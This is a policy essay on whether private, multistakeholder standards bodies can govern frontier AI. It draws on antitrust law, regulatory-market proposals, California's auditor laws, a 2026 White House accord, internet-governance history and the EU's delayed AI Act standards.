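US courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors on terms of sale, even when the reasons are good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. Ten years later it ruled against a maker of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. The company and its allies had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code.

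FINRA faces less of this risk because courts generally don't apply antitrust law to conduct that the SEC closely supervises. The Standards Authority would have no such protection unless Congress provided it. Common tests and reporting forms would probably survive a lawsuit, since a court would weigh their benefits to buyers against any harm to competition. A joint decision to delay new models would be much riskier for the companies because it looks like an agreement to restrict supply. Yet coordinating such delays is one of the most valuable things such a body could do, since a company that pauses alone loses ground to the others.

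If a standards body notifies the government of its activities, a 2004 federal law limits what it owes after losing an antitrust case over them to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount. To qualify, the body's procedures must provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The law does not protect the companies that take part in the body. Three developers writing rules among themselves would struggle to meet the balance requirement, so the founders have a legal reason, as well as a political one, to give rivals, customers and civil society a real share of authority.

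### Competing private regulators

Some researchers would avoid a single industry body. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019 and developed the idea further in 2023. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. To get a licence, a private regulator would have to show that its methods could achieve that outcome. Every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would audit the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

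Private regulators could pay salaries the government can't match, and they would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching the target. The danger is that developers would pick the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results, which could work for car accidents because they happen often enough to measure.

Checking results works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, while a lenient one lets it rise to 1 in 100. Over ten years the strict regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one still has a 90% chance. The government would usually see no difference between their records. To tell them apart, it would have to examine their methods, which takes much of the expertise it was hoping the regulators would provide. Having few customers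 is also a problem. If only five companies build frontier models, a regulator that loses one may lose a fifth or more of its income, so it has a strong reason not to offend any of them.

In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy researcher who soon afterwards spent some months as a White House adviser, proposed a voluntary version. A developer that earned a certificate from a government-authorised private body would gain protection from lawsuits over what its customers did with its models. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. Developers would have a reason to avoid careless certifiers, because they would lose their protection if the government withdrew their certifier's authorisation.

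That trade gives companies a reason to join voluntarily, which the Standards Authority lacks. But victims would lose a claim because of a certificate they had no part in. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that strong liability and regulation, along with a change in the race between developers, are the only way to reduce AI's harms. However, lawsuits come after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Liability may therefore do more than inspection before release to prevent ordinary harms, but less to prevent extreme ones. Ball's plan would give up some protection against ordinary harms to get more protection against extreme ones.

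### California's designated auditors

California considered a similar trade in Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The bill originally called for the state's attorney general to designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations". A developer whose model held a certificate from one of them could have used it as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The version that became law in September 2026 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the state designates to assess the safety and risks of AI systems. It does not include the liability defence.

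Without the shield, victims keep their claims, but a developer has less reason to ask for an assessment. An IVO's report may still help the developer win customers, get cheaper insurance or persuade a court that it took care. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would go much further. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Hadfield was one of the expert advisers, and the plan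 resembles her proposal with Clark in that the state would set the standards and private organisations would do much of the checking.

These recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. A later legislature would also have to consider whether Congress might override state rules, as some members have already tried to do. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*.

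### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for audits without requiring them. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to break into other systems, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

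President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that it came with no enforcement mechanism and that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would pursue wrongdoers. The omission matters because the FTC can treat a company's broken public promise as deception, which makes it the obvious agency to turn a voluntary pledge into an enforceable one.

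The accord also does not define "independent auditor". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might have helped to design the controls it is reviewing, or might accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the argument is sound. Responsible Care's outside audits made little measurable difference, which suggests that hiring an auditor is not enough.

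The timetable makes the gap worse. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at the meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date. Certifying auditors is one of the Standards Authority's main planned jobs, but the authority may not exist until early 2027. The companies may therefore choose their first auditors before the authority can certify any, and those auditors would have an interest in the rules it writes.

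## Which lessons from the internet carry over to AI?

The internet's institutions, like FINRA, are a possible model for an AI governance body. Tech Policy Press's *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* argued in 2023 that three decades of internet governance show the need for inclusion and for forums for exchanging knowledge. How far such lessons apply depends on how similar the problems of governing AI and the internet are.

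### Who gains from following a rule

A company that adopts the internet's protocols can reach everyone else who uses them, so adopting them is in its own interest. Some AI standards work the same way, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Mueller and Yoo suggest others, such as a standard format for describing a model's training data, test results and known limits, and a standard way to report a model's flaws to its developer and to the companies that build on it.

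A safety rule usually costs the company that follows it and mainly protects other people. Suppose five AI companies can each spend $100 million on a precaution that cuts the expected harm from accidents by $300 million. Half of any harm falls on the public. The rest falls equally on the five companies, whoever caused the accident, because they all face the lawsuits, new laws and lost customers that follow. If all five take the precaution, each spends $100 million and avoids $150 million of harm. But a company that drops out saves $100 million and suffers only $30 million more harm, so it gains $70 million. If all five drop out, the public loses $750 million of protection. Preventing this takes a penalty of more than $70 million for each company that leaves. Shared internet protocols don't need such a penalty, because a company that abandons one harms itself.

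Some precautions pay for themselves. An AI developer with better security may win business from banks, much as chemical companies gained by preventing explosions in their own plants.

### Where would the chokepoint be?

Chris McElroy, who has taken part in several internet governance groups, pointed out in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, and that AI has no root. Mark Datysgeld, replying in the comments, argued that this makes AI much harder to control from one place. Anyone can copy a model with published weights, retrain it and run it elsewhere, and existing open models can already do a great deal on a consumer graphics card. He thought the main question was whether the supply of chips, the main distribution platforms or legal requirements could impose limits that nobody could get around, and he considered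 this unlikely.

He is right about models already in circulation, but training a new frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can supply. A chokepoint could therefore exist at the frontier, at least until open models catch up.

| Possible chokepoint | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few chip companies, and the governments that license exports | Doesn't affect models already in circulation |
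| Cloud computing | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | The same companies build AI models or invest in developers |
| Insurance | Insurers | A developer can go without cover unless the law or its customers require it |
| Procurement | Governments and large companies | Reaches only developers that want their business |

Governments or large companies hold all the strongest positions, and a new multistakeholder body would hold none. It could try to get the holders of one to use it on the body's behalf. Cloud companies might agree, for example, to rent large clusters only to developers the body has certified. But that would be an agreement among competitors to refuse customers, which would be hard to defend under antitrust law without government approval. Insurance was so influential in nuclear power partly because US regulators require reactor owners to carry insurance for cleanup after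 an accident.

Web security provides an encouraging precedent. Encryption of web traffic was available by 2000, but for years mainly financial sites used it. Bucknall and colleagues attribute those sites' use of it to the payment card industry, whose rules required it. The industry could impose this rule on shops because they needed to take cards. Companies that process payments for AI agents might one day impose security measures in the same way. However, card companies had their own reason to require encryption, because they lose money to fraud. Payment companies would have less reason to require precautions against harm to people outside the transaction.

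### Speed, rivalry and evidence

AI also changes faster than the early internet did. Bucknall and colleagues estimate that the internet took about two decades to reach as many hosts as MCP had servers after 15 months. Each update to the models that use the protocol can also remove old weaknesses and add new ones, whereas the human weaknesses that email scams exploit vary little over time. A security standard for agents may therefore need revision within months.

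The AI industry is also more concentrated. Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* summarises a workshop where several speakers contrasted the market power of AI companies with the internet's decentralised beginnings. Datysgeld thinks such comparisons overlook academic and open research, much of it in China. It is easier to bring together a few leading firms, as INPO does in nuclear power, but frontier developers compete much more directly than utilities do.

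Governments also have more at stake in AI than in domain names. They can tolerate a private list of domain names because every country needs the list to work and none gains much from having a better one, but a more capable AI model can give a country a military advantage. No private body can hold governments and their militaries responsible. Charles Mok, a Stanford research scholar who has long taken part in internet governance, asks in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* whether people should think more about doing so, and not only about holding companies responsible.

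Compliance is also harder to check for AI models than for internet protocols. If a network violates a protocol, connections tend to fail and engineers notice. Outsiders can likewise connect to an MCP server and look for known flaws. But finding out whether a model would help someone make a weapon requires skilled testers with access to the model, and the model may behave differently outside the test.

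### Can consensus keep pace? The EU's AI standards

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write those standards (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI standards process faces probe*, 2025). The original deadline was April 2025. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

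CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. It is only partly multistakeholder, because companies, trade unions and consumer groups help write the drafts but only national standards bodies vote on them. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that the committee's May 2025 meeting brought together more than 300 experts from 24 countries, and that over 1,000 more worked in national committees.

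The committee missed its deadline by a wide margin. In April 2025 the drafts had not yet entered public consultation, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted a fast track, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and any draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the final vote. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

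The first draft to reach the enquiry, on quality management, failed. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that too few national members, representing too small a share of the population, supported it, and that it drew 1,288 comments. After revisions, CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026 as EN 18286. According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took legal effect on 14 October, nearly three and a half years after the Commission's request.

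The others are further behind. The German standards body DIN (2026) was still collecting comments on the risk-management draft until 11 November. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists the cybersecurity standard for publication in January 2027, so CEN and CENELEC will miss their revised target for at least that standard.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the delayed standards as one reason that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. A private committee's lateness therefore helped to delay legal duties. Companies that would rather not have these duties may sit on that committee, so the arrangement gives them a reason to work slowly, although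 the delays alone don't show that anyone stalled deliberately.

JTC 21 had a harder task than most standards groups, since its texts must protect fundamental rights and satisfy the Commission. It also shows only part of the problem, because its standards cover high-risk uses of AI, while the frontier models that change fastest come under a separate code of practice. The only standard to take effect so far covers how an organisation manages its work, as Responsible Care's audits did, so the hardest standards are probably still to come.

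### Civil society in the European committee

EU rules give special status to organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for committee officers, these organisations may join any working group with the same rights as other experts, comment on drafts and submit a formal opinion. Voters see the opinion, but it doesn't count in the vote.

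In the same slides, the trade unions describe the right of opinion as having "limited teeth" and the system as "pay to play". Companies recover the cost of taking part by selling products that meet the standard, but unions have to find the money elsewhere. The confederation has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff to cover standards on all subjects, and about 14 to 17 experts on technical committees. To influence the votes, it would need an expert in each of 34 national bodies.

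Civil society's main tool is commenting on drafts, and the fast track weakens it. When a draft passes its enquiry and skips the final vote, the committee leaves the comments for the next version. Even if a union correctly points out a flaw, companies could still use the flawed text for years with a legal presumption in their favour.

Outsiders also struggle to see what the committee does. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted the group's concern that the public could not see the committee's agendas, minutes or membership. The group wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. On 25 November the Ombudsman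 closed the case without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to promote openness and inclusion, but this decision doesn't give the public access to the minutes.

### Are private standards the best available option?

Mueller and Yoo defend private standards with an idea from the economist Harold Demsetz, who called it a fallacy to reject a real institution because it falls short of an imaginary one. An ideal regulator would be democratic, expert, fast and cheap, but these qualities conflict, since democratic procedures take time and the best experts often have a stake in the outcome. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare private standards with government regulation as it works in practice, and prefer private standards for their decentralised structure, use of expertise, speed and reach across borders.

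Their best argument is that a bad government standard binds everyone, while a bad private one loses users. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given police access to encrypted communications. Few people adopted it, and the government abandoned it within a few years, after a researcher exposed serious flaws. By contrast, Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the way to connect devices to local networks because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies also compete with each other. Tim Berners-Lee helped found the W3C after losing patience with the IETF.

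Letting people choose between standards works when they suffer from a bad choice themselves. A family whose Wi-Fi standard is slow soon notices. An AI developer that picks a lenient safety standard saves money, while an accident can harm people who had no say in the choice. Competition may then favour the weakest standard, which was a risk when less demanding timber labels appeared alongside the Forest Stewardship Council's.

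The EU's AI Act also complicates the comparison with government. Mueller and Yoo treat it as a leading example of traditional regulation, but it depends on private standards for its detail. JTC 21, the committee writing those standards, has been slow, which counts against the idea that consensus is quick. Mueller and Yoo could fairly reply that national votes and legal consequences slowed the committee, and that companies wrote and spread MCP in months. But MCP suits its adopters, while the IETF's AI Preferences group, which is private and voluntary, has missed its deadlines over rules that would cost somebody money.

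Mueller and Yoo think that good design and government support can manage the weaknesses of private standards, including the risk of capture. Their case is strong for protocols and reporting formats. For costly safety rules, however, government support would have to include penalties. That would be regulation that uses private standards, which may well be better than regulation or private standards alone, but it isn't the voluntary system they defend.

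### Mok, Bekele and ICANN's record

Mok doubts that anyone could recreate the internet's institutions for AI. He credits them to a rare combination: a research network that was just becoming commercial, a US government that wanted to hand over the network's administration, and pioneers who had debated for years how to run it. Domain names also have to be unique, which lets ICANN collect recurring fees and spend some on helping people take part. People in the 1990s wanted one internet for the whole world, he writes, but hardly anyone wants a single AI. Governments see "AI sovereignty" as a way to protect their languages and independence. AI governance also begins with companies and governments already in control, leaving no place for civil society.

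Sophia Bekele, who fought ICANN over .africa, replied on CircleID that Mok had overlooked the record of people who challenged ICANN. One of her examples is the .persiangulf case, which she says ICANN's review process dismissed in January 2026, after 11 years and more than $274,000 in panel fees, because the company that brought it had not legally existed since 2018. She thought Mok was offering ICANN as a model for AI. When he answered that he had argued the opposite, she pointed to a 2024 post in which he had called ICANN a "potential model".

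Mok's and Bekele's positions are closer than the exchange suggests, since both now reject ICANN as a template and think its mandate too narrow for AI. Mok mainly wants civil society to share power from the start. Bekele wants a forum that can examine the conduct of an organisation's staff as well as its board's decisions, safeguards against procedural traps like the one that ended her lawsuit, and a share for poorer countries in writing the rules.

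Better drafting could reduce the faults Bekele complains about. The founders of an AI body could let review panels order remedies, require each claimant to prove every year that it still exists, and state which court hears a case if a panel can't. But drafting can't supply the conditions Mok describes. An AI body could collect regular fees for assessments, but it would depend on a handful of large customers, whereas ICANN's income ultimately comes from millions of domain names.

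### What late security cost the internet

Bucknall and colleagues treat the internet more as a warning than a model. Its early engineers trusted one another and gave little thought to security, and adding it later took decades. In 2017, 17 years after the IETF published the standard for encrypted web traffic, half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default. DNSSEC, which protects domain-name lookups from forgery, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10 percent. Both technologies worked, but each site or network had to adopt them at its own expense, and the benefit depended largely on others adopting them too.

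Web encryption spread once a free service called Let's Encrypt made it easy, browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required it on federal websites. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI agents: free automatic checks of MCP servers, warnings before an agent connects to an unverified server, and purchasing rules for governments and large companies.

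MCP already has some of the same difficulty. Its first method for registering software with restricted servers proved hard to implement safely, and one study found a flaw in 96.6% of the servers it tested. In November 2025 the project moved to another method but kept the old one as a fallback to avoid breaking existing software. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim to have measured an overall security deficit in MCP, and they accept that concentrated control might help, though MCP's leaders have already declined at least one proposed fix.

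More broadly, AI safety rules are easiest to adopt before companies have built products around the alternative. But if a body standardises a test too soon, developers may train their models to pass it. An expiry date on each standard would limit that damage.

### Who speaks for the public?

Mok, Bekele, the European unions and Corporate Europe Observatory all want people outside industry to have more say, but they ask for different things. The unions want money and votes, Corporate Europe Observatory wants published records, and Bekele wants poorer countries to write the rules alongside richer ones. Bekele welcomes the declaration on AI that 88 governments and other parties signed in New Delhi in February 2026, but Mok finds it insufficient because civil society had too little part in it.

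An industry body could meet several of these demands by publishing its minutes, paying civil-society experts, and giving them a chamber that can block a standard. Companies would still decide whether to create that chamber, and its members would have no public mandate because nobody elects them. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could benefit from their criticism but could not claim to speak for everyone a model might harm.

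Elected legislatures have a better claim than private bodies to decide how much risk the public should bear. They lack the expertise to write the tests, so a reasonable division is for the legislature to set the limit and the private body to work out how to measure risk against it. As JTC 21 shows, delays by the private body can also delay the public rules, unless the law includes simpler default requirements that apply in the meantime.

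### Sorting the design features

| Design feature | Prospects for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open technical standards for connecting software and reporting flaws | Carries over | Companies gain by using them |
| Published drafts, minutes and votes | Carries over | Cheap, and useful in any field |
| Limits on seats per employer, and random selection | Carries over | Helps even more where a few firms employ most of the experts |
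| Fixed voting shares for each interest | Carries over, with a default standard | Without a default, a group that wants no rule can simply block |
| Independent review with power to order remedies | Carries over | Founders can write it into the bylaws |
| Compulsory membership and large penalties | Needs a state | Leaving a safety scheme saves money |
| Inspection of unreleased models | Needs a state if developers refuse | Companies control the access |
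| Joint delays of risky models | Needs a state | Antitrust law, and the reward for breaking ranks |
| Enforcement through a single shared list | Depends on conditions AI lacks | AI has no equivalent of the root zone |
| Compliance without enforcement | Depends on conditions AI lacks, except for protocols | Safety rules have weak network effects |
| Neutrality between rival states | Depends on conditions AI lacks | Governments want an advantage in AI for themselves |

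It is hardest to say whether fixed voting shares would carry over. They would work in an AI body if its founders agreed to them, but the three companies planning the Standards Authority have little commercial reason to agree. A legislature could change that by recognising only standards from bodies that give other interests a real vote, much as US law already limits antitrust damages only for bodies with balanced procedures. This condition would work best if imposed early, because companies will have more to lose by sharing control once a body's standards determine who can sell a model.
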